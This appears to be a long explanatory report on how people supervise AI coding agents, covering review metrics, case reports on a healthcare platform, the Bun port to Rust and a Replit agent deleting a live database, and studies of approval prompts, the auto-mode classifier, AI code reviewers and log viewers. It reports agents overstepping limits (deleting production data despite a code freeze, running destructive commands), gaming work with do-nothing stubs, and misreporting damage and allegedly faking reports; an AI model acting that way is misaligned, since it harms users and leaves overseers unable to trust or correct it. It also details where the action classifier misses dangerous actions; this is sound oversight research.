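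In He and colleagues' study, AI-labelled pull requests were also 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier work. This is not evidence that AI-written code lasts longer, because the figure doesn't measure how often pull requests were later undone.

The researchers also checked whether authors opened a bug fix in the same project soon after an AI-written change. Authors opened more fixes after these changes, but they also opened more new features, so they seem to have been busier in general. The test is imprecise because about 45% of all pull requests were followed by a fix within a week, and the researchers could not tell which fixes concerned the same code.

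Counts of reviews and comments don't measure whether review succeeds, but they are worth tracking because they can show that reviewers' effort is falling. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI and found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. He et al. recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any output target, and deciding in advance which changes can be merged without human review.

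A better measure of quality would count the faults that review missed. A team can trace each serious fault in its live software back to the change that introduced it, then record whether a person reviewed that change and what they checked. Useful numbers take months to collect, and they omit faults that nobody has noticed.

A faster method is to pick merged changes at random, including those that no person reviewed, and have two people examine them separately. Suppose one finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's defects. If that reviewer also found half of all defects, the total is about 20. The two lists contain 16 different defects, so about 4 remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if some defects are hard for everyone to see, as silent defects usually are.

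A team could also plant known defects in a few changes, record how many the reviewers catch and how long they spend reviewing, and remove the defects before release. None of the company studies measured detection and working time together. Reviewers who know about the exercise may look harder than usual, like the participant in the silent-defect experiment who began to suspect a trap, so the team's everyday detection rate is probably lower.

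## Case reports: work too large to read line by line

In 2026, an operator with no formal software training had agents build the platform that runs a healthcare practice, and an engineer had agents translate half a million lines of code in 11 days. Neither read all the code. They relied on tests, on agents that reviewed other agents' work, and on a delay between finishing a change and depending on it. Both projects went into use, but these safeguards missed some faults. In a third case, from 2025, an agent deleted a live database after its user told it to change nothing.

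### A healthcare platform built without a programmer

Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator of the healthcare platform twice and compared her account with six months of project records. She wanted software for note-taking, scheduling and payroll, along with background functions such as access control and backups. For each feature, she described what she wanted and approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. The work then went through four steps:

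1. Claude Code wrote the change, and the project's tests ran.
2. A separate agent, which had not seen the first agent's conversation, reviewed the change.
3. The change went to staging, a private copy of the platform where the operator could try it.
4. The operator decided whether to put it into the live platform.

She could also start fresh agents to audit wider parts of the system. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question, without showing any model the others' answers.

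The operator let agents do the writing and most of the technical review, but she alone decided what went live and which lessons went into the project's lasting instructions, where a bad rule could affect every later session. The agents never had access to production data.

She could open a scheduling page in staging and see if it did what she wanted, but she had to rely on other software to check whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished.

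"I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She had faults recreated to confirm that the matching tests failed, a way to get diagnostic evidence without reading code. When she confirmed a real fault, she had the agent fix it and look for similar ones elsewhere.

The paper doesn't count the defects that the tests and reviewing agents caught, but it compares the project's checks with four outside references, including a well-known list of common software weaknesses and the security rules for American health data. The checks addressed 69 of the 84 relevant items (82.1%). Nobody had consulted the references when creating the checks, although the references are public and the models may have learned from them. That coverage is a good result for someone without training, but it shows only that a check existed for each of the 69 items, not that the check worked or that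 the platform was secure.

### Checks that gave false reassurance

Most of the faults that Ferris and Bonilla describe were in the checks themselves. The remedy suggested for each fault in the last column of the table is not from their paper.

| Check | What went wrong | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Backup monitors | Confirmed that intermediate steps had happened, not that a usable backup existed | Restore a backup on a spare machine |
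| An audit | Stopped running without reporting a failure | Send an alert when a result is late |
| A report of the pass rate | Counted only the checks that had produced a result | Compare the results with a fixed list of expected checks |
| A monitor with automatic repair | Mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it | Let the monitor alert someone but not act |

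The pass-rate error is easy to overlook. Suppose a platform has 100 checks, of which 88 pass, 2 fail and 10 have stopped running. A report that leaves out the 10 stopped checks gives a pass rate of 98% (88 of 90), although only 88% of all the checks passed. If the two failing checks also stop running, the reported rate rises to 100%.

The automatic repair did the most harm because it disrupted the practice's operations. This monitor could act on a wrong result, while the other three faults falsely reassured the operator.

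The operator discovered that her checks could fail, but the paper does not report how each fault was found or how long it had lasted. More reviewing agents might not have helped much. The agents that wrote and reviewed the code all used Anthropic's Claude models, so they may have missed the same errors, and she would have had to judge what each new reviewer had actually examined.

### How one engineer supervised the Bun port

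Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and bundles, tests and installs JavaScript code. Users download it more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code runs on it. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that many of Bun's bugs came from mistakes in managing memory, such as using memory after releasing it. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

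Sumner asked for a port, meaning a translation that keeps the program's behaviour and structure. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, then had Claude write the result as a guide. Agents then produced a second document on how long each piece of memory had to last. Other agents reviewed both documents, and Sumner read them too.

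He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. He ran about 50 automated workflows, in which one instance of Claude typically made a change, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. At peak, about 64 instances ran at once.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows and reading their output. When something went wrong, he usually changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. About two minutes into the main run, for example, some instances began using commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted work in a folder they all shared. He prohibited those commands and restarted the run.

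A later problem was harder to notice. The translated code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, and Sumner asked the agents to get it to compile. Some of them replaced the faulty functions with stubs, which compile but do nothing. He noticed the stubs and some suspiciously long comments justifying workarounds, and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. He says both problems stopped within hours.

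Some of Bun's tests deliberately exhaust a machine's resources. Instructions were not enough to prevent this, so he used the operating system to limit the memory and processing power the tests could use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

### What stood in for reading a million lines

The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need about 2,000 hours to read them, or a year of full-time work. Sumner read "a lot of the code" alongside the Zig original, but didn't say how much. Sumner also checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the two.

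He gives three examples of bugs that those agents caught before the merge. In one, the code called an outside library to close a connection, which the library would do a moment later. But Rust automatically frees memory when the code that owns it ends, so the library would have used memory that had already been freed, and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible. The reviewing agent had received only the diff and an instruction to assume the code was wrong. These examples don't show how often such reviewers miss bugs.

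The existing tests were the main evidence that the port worked. They were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux they made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after every test had passed on every platform. He says the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were running. The healthcare operator's silent audit shows that this manual check is worth doing.

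Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, objects to this reliance on tests in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests are good enough to catch everything in a million unreviewed lines. The question is fair, although Kelley is not a neutral critic, since the port reflects on his language, and he ignores both the agents' reviews and Sumner's reading when he calls the lines "unreviewed".

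Part of the answer is that in the port, the tests only had to show that the Rust version of Bun behaved like the Zig version, which people were already using. That is easier than showing that Bun was free of bugs. The tests could do this for any behaviour they covered, but they could not reveal a fault that both versions shared, and at least one error in the Zig code survived the translation.

Sumner was relying on Rust's compiler as well as the tests to catch memory mistakes. The compiler's protection is also incomplete, because about 4% of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler cannot verify.

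### What the tests and reviewers missed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, which are things that worked before the port and broke because of it. The team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is one of them in simplified form:

```
Zig:   assert(add_file(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(add_file(file) == expected)
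```

The Zig and Rust lines both add a file to a list and check the result. Zig runs its line in every version of the program, but Rust removes the whole line, including the part that adds the file, from the release version. As a result, a feature that updates a web page while a developer edits it broke in some cases in the release version, though it worked in the debug version that developers use for testing. A reviewer who compared the two lines without knowing this rule would probably have approved the translation.

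Another regression came from a temporary value that nobody replaced. The Zig version stored long filenames in blocks of 2,048, but an agent used 64 and noted in a comment that this was temporary. The change reduced the maximum number of filenames from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded. A search for comments about unfinished work might have caught this without anyone reading the surrounding code.

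Between merging the port and releasing it, Sumner's team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and fed huge numbers of generated inputs to the parts of Bun that read code and data files. Those inputs led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed. Claude Code began using the port on 17 June. Sumner reports that startup became 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed."

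The first stable release, *Bun 1.4* (2026), followed on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Two weeks later, the release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) listed at least 13 fixes for regressions in 1.4.0. In one, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less were cut off early. In another, a command for deleting a folder and its contents gave an error instead. Several notes name other software that the regression broke, which suggests users found some of these faults by running their own programs.

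Bun does not say in the notes which of the 13 came from the port. It says 1.4 fixes more than 2,900 issues and adds many new features, and any of that work could have broken something. The port's error count may therefore be higher than the earlier 19, but there is no basis for adding all 13 to it.

Sumner also counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. In one test, bundling the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 MB of memory before and 609 MB after. Prisma, a company that runs Bun in its hosting service, found that the port behaved better than the stable version it had been testing. But its engineers wrote that the unsafe code still needed auditing and the translated code still needed review. They also wanted the parts that did not yet follow normal Rust style to be reworked in pieces small enough for a person to understand.

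### An agent that deleted a live database

Replit is an online service whose agent builds and runs applications for its users. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build an application around a database of business contacts. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days on the project and had told the agent to freeze the code, meaning it should make no more changes. SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had instructions to show all proposed changes before making them.

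The agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. Lemkin discovered this when he returned to the project. The instruction to show changes first should have given him a chance to object, but the agent showed him nothing beforehand, so he could inspect only the result.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not undo the damage. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent had said a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He later found that the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually, so the accounts differ on how he did it, but they agree that the agent was wrong.

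Agents' false claims more often overstate success. This one overstated the damage, which could have been just as harmful if Lemkin had believed it and given up. Another source was available, since The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature that says it covers database changes. Someone in this position should check the service's documentation or ask its support staff before relying on the agent's account, especially because a rollback can also undo later work.

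Many headlines called the false claim a lie. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or might not have known about the recovery options, and the published exchanges don't show which. According to NDTV, he also alleged that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and reports. When he asked why it had deleted the database, it answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. A language model produced that explanation afterwards, so it is poor evidence of the cause.

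Replit's response is better evidence of what went wrong. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development, and said this "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. He also announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their live code. The planning-only mode suggests that Lemkin's freeze had been only an instruction to the model, with nothing in the software to enforce it.

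### Conditions for accepting unread code

The three supervisors differed in what they could check, what they could undo and how much they knew.

| | Healthcare platform | Bun port | Replit database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Built up during the project, often after failures | A large set written for the old version | Of little use, because the harm came from a command and not from faulty code |
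| Reversibility | Changes waited in staging, but the backup monitors were unreliable | The Zig version remained the stable release for 14 weeks after the merge | Lemkin could restore the data, but the agent told him he couldn't |
| Separation of test and live systems | Agents could not reach production data | Most users stayed on the old version during testing | The agent could delete live data while doing development work |
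| Supervisor's knowledge | Knew the practice but had no formal software training | Had created the original program | Knew what he wanted built but was misinformed about recovery |

Sumner could use tests in place of so much reading because the old program supplied the right answers. Most requests to a coding agent are for new behaviour, with no earlier version to compare against. The shop owner who wants free delivery on orders of £50 or more can't test her new rule against the old one, because the two are supposed to differ. The healthcare operator had the same problem with every new feature and had to judge the result herself in staging. The Bun case is therefore a better guide to other translations, or to reorganising code without changing what it does, than to building new features.

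Separating test and live systems has the clearest support. The healthcare platform kept them separate through permissions and system design, and Replit introduced the separation because the deletion had been possible without it. Separation works even when the agent ignores an instruction and the supervisor isn't watching, but it protects only what the agent can't reach. Jarmak discusses a database incident in which both the live data and the recovery data were within reach, and points out that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of an agent's capabilities.

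Being able to undo the change gave Sumner time to find faults before most users ran into them. This depended on some people using the new version in the meantime, since a fault that nobody encounters stays hidden. A release also can't be fully undone, because going back to the old version of Bun doesn't restore the hours someone lost to a broken program.

Knowledge of the software mattered most when the agents' work looked finished. Sumner recognised stubs as a way of avoiding the task, whereas someone who knew less might have been pleased that there were fewer compiler errors. The operator knew enough to judge a payroll page but not, at first, to ask whether a backup monitor had ever confirmed a usable backup. But knowing the software did not make reading the code reliable. Sumner knew the program better than almost anyone, and he and at least two reviewing agents still missed the line that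 dropped a file.

### How far three cases can be trusted

A single failure can disprove a general claim. The Replit deletion, for example, showed that telling an agent to change nothing is not enough to protect a database. We can't tell from one case how often agents ignore such instructions, and Replit's product has changed since 2025.

The Bun port shows that one engineer can supervise a translation of this size and end up with software that people use, but not that another team would manage it. Sumner had an unusually thorough set of tests, early access to a new model, and computing that would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. He also writes that he didn't expect the attempt to work. If it had failed in the first week, he might never have published an account of it, and other people's failed attempts may have gone unreported for the same reason.

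Neither success had a comparison group. Ferris and Bonilla say they can't tell whether the operator's workflow reduced the number of defects. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the port by hand, but nobody knows how many regressions they would have introduced.

The source of each account also affects how far it can be trusted. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his employer's model doing impressive work on his employer's product. The healthcare operator was assessing a system she had created, although the researchers checked her account against records where they could. Masad confirmed the central fact of the Replit case against his company's interest, which makes it unusually reliable, but the details come mainly from Lemkin's posts.

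Outsiders can check some of Sumner's claims. Bun's code is public, anyone can repeat the memory test, and Willison (2026) found the version number 1.4.0 inside his copy of Claude Code when the latest public release was still 1.3.14. Other claims are harder to verify. Sumner writes that his team was already testing the Zig version around the clock with randomly generated programs, while Kelley says the team told him on calls that it was doing no such testing. Kelley gives no dates, so both could be right about different periods.

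## Tools that help people review: what tests of them found

A review tool can save time, make reviewers more confident or help them catch more errors, but it may do only one of these. In one experiment, a clearer display of an agent's log helped people find errors sooner and made them more confident in their wrong answers, but it did not meaningfully change their accuracy. Automatic checks of dangerous commands have the strongest results. In a company's own test, one such check blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while people stopped the same commands only 14% of the time. AI code reviewers did less well, approving at least 45% of the faulty changes in a recent test.

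### Why people approve nearly every prompt

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default showed users an approval prompt before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they either read plans more closely than prompts or find more in them to disagree with.

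People who face many permission prompts look for ways to avoid them. Of the 16 users questioned for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. One such click can permit far more than the user intended, since a rule that always allows Python allows anything a Python script can do, including deleting files.

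*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and found that failures of user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had not made clear what the command would do.

Anthropic tested how well people catch a dangerous command by having a research company hire 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like automation complacency, though testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so developers at work may be more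 careful.

### How auto mode works and what it misses

Auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier, which here is a language model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic describes three levels of checking:

1. The agent can read and search files without a check, because this changes nothing.
2. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because the user can review and undo those edits later.
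3. Everything else, including shell commands and changes to files elsewhere, goes to the classifier unless a narrow rule already allows it.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the output of its commands. Anthropic leaves these out so that neither the agent's justifications nor hostile text in a file or web page can influence the decision. A fast first stage blocks any doubtful action, and a slower second stage re-examines only the blocked ones. If the block stands, the agent has to try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

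| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real unauthorised actions missed (of 52) | Invented data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (pull request) may not be agreeing to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

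Auto mode did much better than the testers in the experiment, blocking 937 of the 1,053 commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. But those commands were clearly dangerous, and the classifier's misses mostly come from misjudging what the user meant. A developer who typed "Clean up the PR" knows whether she wanted the history overwritten. The testers couldn't draw on such knowledge, because the company had inserted the command into a project that wasn't theirs. Anthropic says auto mode may be a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action, and it recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

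The evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users in different modes may have been doing different work. As evidence that the classifier is useful, Anthropic also reports that it blocked an action in about 10% of sessions at the company Gusto. False alarms alone could explain this. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, about 10% of sessions with 26 actions would contain at least one.

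Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models with no permission checks, so auto mode had almost nothing to improve. The test's results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence for automatic checking. There, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, compared with 5.83% with Codex's automatic review.

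According to the third-party *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November. Supervisors who used to see each command now have to look for it in the log. They still have to review the code, because auto mode lets the agent edit project files without checking the changes, such as a line that says "greater than 50". Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do.

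### How many faulty changes AI reviewers catch

An AI code reviewer receives a finished change and the request behind it, then approves the change or reports defects. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models on 90 changes that various coding agents had written for Django. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers judged 55 wrong and 35 correct, using stricter tests and their own checks.

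The models could read the project's code and write and run tests, but they could not access the internet or see the official fix. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

| Reviewer | Wrong changes approved at low, medium and high effort | Correct changes rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67%, 47%, 45% | 2, 2, 2 | $0.04 to $0.12 |
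| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65%, 60%, 49% | 2, 3, 3 | $0.02 to $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78%, 64%, 51% | 2, 7, 4 | Under $0.01 |

Reviewers approved fewer wrong changes at higher effort. At low effort, Opus approved 18 changes without reasoning first, and 6 of those were wrong. When a reviewer rejected a wrong change, it usually named the actual defect, although Opus and Sonnet judged whether it had, and no person checked their judgements.

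False alarms were rare, but they can still make up a large share of rejections. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes that pass their tests, and 167 are wrong, the rate Shen and colleagues calculate for Django. At medium effort, Opus would reject about 88 of the wrong changes and approve 79. It would also reject about 48 of the 833 correct ones, so more than a third of its rejections would be mistakes. Of the changes it approved, 9% would be wrong, compared with 17% before review. The number of false alarms is especially uncertain because the test included only 35 correct changes.

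The reviewers may have done better than these figures suggest. The stricter tests come from the official fixes, and for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, a model judged that the original request might not require the tested behaviour, so some of the "wrong" approvals may have been right. The sample also leaves out the easiest mistakes, because every change in it had already passed tests. The programmers in the silent-defect experiment resolved 39% of the defects, but they worked on short functions, so the two results don't show whether people or AI reviewers are better.

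Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that puts every change through an AI reviewer. They registered their plan for the Opus tests in advance and published an unflattering result, which makes bias less of a worry. The experiment measured how many defects AI reviewers caught working alone. No developer read the comments, so it can't show how many comments people would act on, or whether an AI reviewer helps a person catch more defects.

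That last question matters because companies may use AI review instead of human review. At the business that doubled its pull requests, AI reviews became much more common as human reviews declined. An AI reviewer that catches half of the plausible mistakes for a few cents is a good addition to human review, but a poor replacement for it because it misses the other half.

### Whether the reviewer shares the author's blind spots

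If one copy of a model writes code and another reviews it, both may make the same mistake. To test this directly, researchers would have several models write changes and have each model review its own changes and the others'. Shen and colleagues did not run this test, but some of their results suggest that the concern is reasonable.

Django is public, so a model may have seen the official fix during training. Given only the description of a problem, with no code, Opus reproduced 67% of the fix's changed lines that did not already appear in the description. In reviews where memorization seemed decisive, Opus approved 71% of wrong changes, compared with 46% in other reviews. It may have compared the change with the memorized fix instead of checking whether the change worked. The problems in those reviews may also have been harder, so this is only an association. A model that wrote the change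 could have memorized the same fix if it was trained on the same public code, but neither model would have memorized a company's private code.

The models also made some of the same mistakes. A software error had left out three changes, which the researchers gave to the reviewers later. Two of the three were wrong under the final labels, but every model approved both at every effort setting. These may have been difficult cases, but a second Claude model would not have caught the errors. Repeating a review with the same model may not help much either, since Opus gave the same verdict on all 20 changes it reviewed twice.

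A separate copy of the model that wrote the code can still be a useful reviewer if it doesn't receive the first copy's explanation. Anthropic found that its auto-mode classifier did worse at catching unauthorised actions when it received the agent's messages and command output. Sumner, who supervised the Bun port, gave his reviewing agents only the diff. This prevents the first copy from persuading the reviewer, but both can still misread a requirement in the same way, such as taking "£50 or more" to mean "more than £50".

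### Log viewers don't always help people find errors

Some tools help a person read an agent's log. In *Agent ATO*, Kawamoto, Higo and Kula (2026) sort the entries into timelines of searches, edits and commands, but they have not yet tested whether this saves effort. Yan and colleagues' diagram viewer, VibeTrace, also lets the user return to an earlier step, correct the agent there and continue without losing the preceding work.

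Other studies have compared such displays with existing ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) used Magentic-UI, an agent that mainly browses the web. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested a viewer for long research tasks.

| Tool | People | What they did | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeTrace | 20 | Answered questions about log excerpts | 44 seconds per question instead of 100 | 95% instead of 76% |
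| AgentGUI | 8 | Answered questions about whole runs | Faster, clearly so for two of five kinds of question | 93% instead of 80% |
| AgentStepper | 12 | Found out why a run had failed | Everyone had 12 minutes | 6 of 10 instead of 2 of 12 |
| New display for Magentic-UI | 12 | Judged whether the agent's answer was right | Faster | No meaningful difference |

The first two tests mixed questions about what the agent had done with questions about what had gone wrong, so the overall scores don't show how much better people became at finding errors. The last two rows cover only finding errors, although the errors in *AgentStepper*'s test were in the agent programs themselves.

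Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a clear log can mislead. In their first study, a participant ordering food through the agent read in the log that it had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart contained two. In a second study, people compared three kinds of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements.

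The researchers then built a display that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect in a group of 12. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

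A developer could make the same mistake with a coding agent. A diagram might show that the agent read the delivery code, edited one function and ran the tests, all in a sensible order, but it wouldn't show what an order of exactly £50 costs. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a related finding that, for agents that operate a computer, the method of oversight had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on how well they corrected them.

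Software can also compare an agent's report with the agent's log for the reader. FaithDetector does this, but Yang and colleagues have tested only its accuracy.

### Hedwig learns when to ask

Developers want an agent to ask them some questions, but not about every action. Shukla and colleagues cite a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. They built Hedwig, a coding agent that uses the developer's earlier decisions to learn when to ask.

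Hedwig always enforces some rules, such as never writing to a particular folder. For other actions, it calculates a score from 13 features, including the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In the researchers' demonstration, an action that scored above 0.90 went ahead silently. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it went ahead, but Hedwig flagged it for inspection afterwards. Below 0.20, Hedwig stopped and asked the developer. After each decision by the developer, Hedwig adjusts how much the features count.

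The test of Hedwig used two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, instead of real ones. Hedwig learned from 20 decisions by each, then made 11 changes to a small program. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which changes needed a question. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked about all four changes that needed a question and two that didn't. Claude Code, which had written instructions to ask before such changes, asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, no change needed a question, but Hedwig asked four questions and Claude Code asked none. Each result comes from a single run. The test didn't measure whether Hedwig saves time or catches defects.

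Learning from approvals also has a weakness. Hedwig treats an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that a developer wants fewer questions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, so a typical user might meet that threshold without reviewing the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. If Hedwig then asks less often, the developer gets fewer chances to correct it.

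In one of the published examples, the invented cautious developer refused changes to the program's interface and data structure, which Hedwig rates as risky. According to the paper's explanation of the numbers, learning from those decisions made a high risk rating count slightly more towards automatic approval than before. Either the explanation has the sign reversed, or Hedwig learned the opposite of what the researchers intended.

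### What to show the person who has to decide

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed approval designs and found that most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on one line, which is often not enough to judge the command. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the file contains.

Sometimes even a full description of an action isn't enough to show the user a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is harmless, so the user can recognise the problem only by connecting this request with the earlier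 copying.

One study tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, not programming, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
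| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

This experiment measured errors caught, speed and confidence together. More information helped people refuse unsafe requests, but they took longer and found the work more demanding. People's confidence matched their accuracy better with the last screen than with the full log. The screen's apparent advantage over the log in catching unsafe requests could be due to chance. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the screen and the same number with the log.

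Even with the short description, people refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. One likely reason is that they had nothing else to do and half the requests were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command while doing other work. The detailed screen may therefore help less in everyday use. It also takes about 17 seconds longer than a plain prompt, or nearly half an hour over 100 prompts. It makes more sense to let an automatic check handle routine actions and use the detailed screen only for the few that need a person.

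Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, apply a similar idea to finished work and propose that the agent choose its evidence to suit both the task and the user. An experienced developer may want to inspect the code, while a beginner may do better with a visible result. They have not built or tested such a system. They define verifiability as how often a person's judgement of the work is correct. Researchers could use this measure to compare a preview, a diff and a list of test results by how many errors people catch with each. The paper leaves open how much evidence people can take in before their judgement suffers.

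For the online shop, suitable evidence might be a short table of charges produced by running the new code:

| Order total | Destination | Delivery charge |
|---|---|---|
| £49.99 | Home | £4 |
| £50.00 | Home | £4 |
| £60.00 | Home | £0 |
| £60.00 | Australia | £0 |

The owner could see in seconds that the second row is wrong and that the fourth would lose her money, without reading any code. But this works only if the table includes those two rows. An agent that has misread "£50 or more" may not include an order of exactly £50, and one that doesn't account for foreign parcels won't include Australia. The owner would do better to choose some of the rows herself.

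## A worked review of one agent session

This session is invented, and it has more faults than most so that the reviewer has something to find at each step. Staff at an online shop can download all orders as a spreadsheet. A bookkeeper loads it into accounting software, which identifies each column by its position. The shop's developer asks a coding agent to add a date filter to the export, keep the columns in the same order, leave the database structure alone, and run the whole test suite at the end.

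The agent takes 140 steps and then reports: "I added a date filter, so staff can now export the orders between any two dates. The column order and database structure are unchanged, and all tests pass."

Most of the review steps here are advice from guides by agent companies and experienced engineers, not experimental results. Writing a test for one specific mistake is the step with the best evidence.

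### Before the run: deciding what counts as done

OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends that a request state the goal, the context, the constraints, and what should be true when the task is done. The developer's request is weakest on the last of these, so she writes her own list of those conditions before the agent starts.

| Statement | How to check it |
|---|---|
| An export from 1 to 31 March contains every order placed in March and no others | Export test orders placed just inside and just outside those dates |
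| An export without dates still contains every order | Run one |
| The header row is the same as before | Compare the old and new files |
| The database has the same tables, columns and indexes | Compare its structure before and after |
| Every test ran on the final version of the code | Look at the last test run in the log |

(An index is a lookup list that a database keeps so that it can search faster.)

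Writing the list makes her settle two questions the request left open. She decides that "31 March" means the whole day, and that staff can still leave the dates out. If she waited until she saw the code, she might accept whatever the agent had chosen.

Anthropic's *Best practices* similarly advises ending a written specification with a check that the whole feature works. Anthropic also suggests asking for a plan first, unless the user could describe the diff in one sentence, as the developer could here. For the instruction about the test suite, she could have used a Stop hook, a script that prevents Claude Code from ending its turn until a check passes. Claude Code ends the turn anyway after the hook has blocked it eight times in a row, but a hook is still much more reliable than a sentence in the request.

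### Splitting the report into claims

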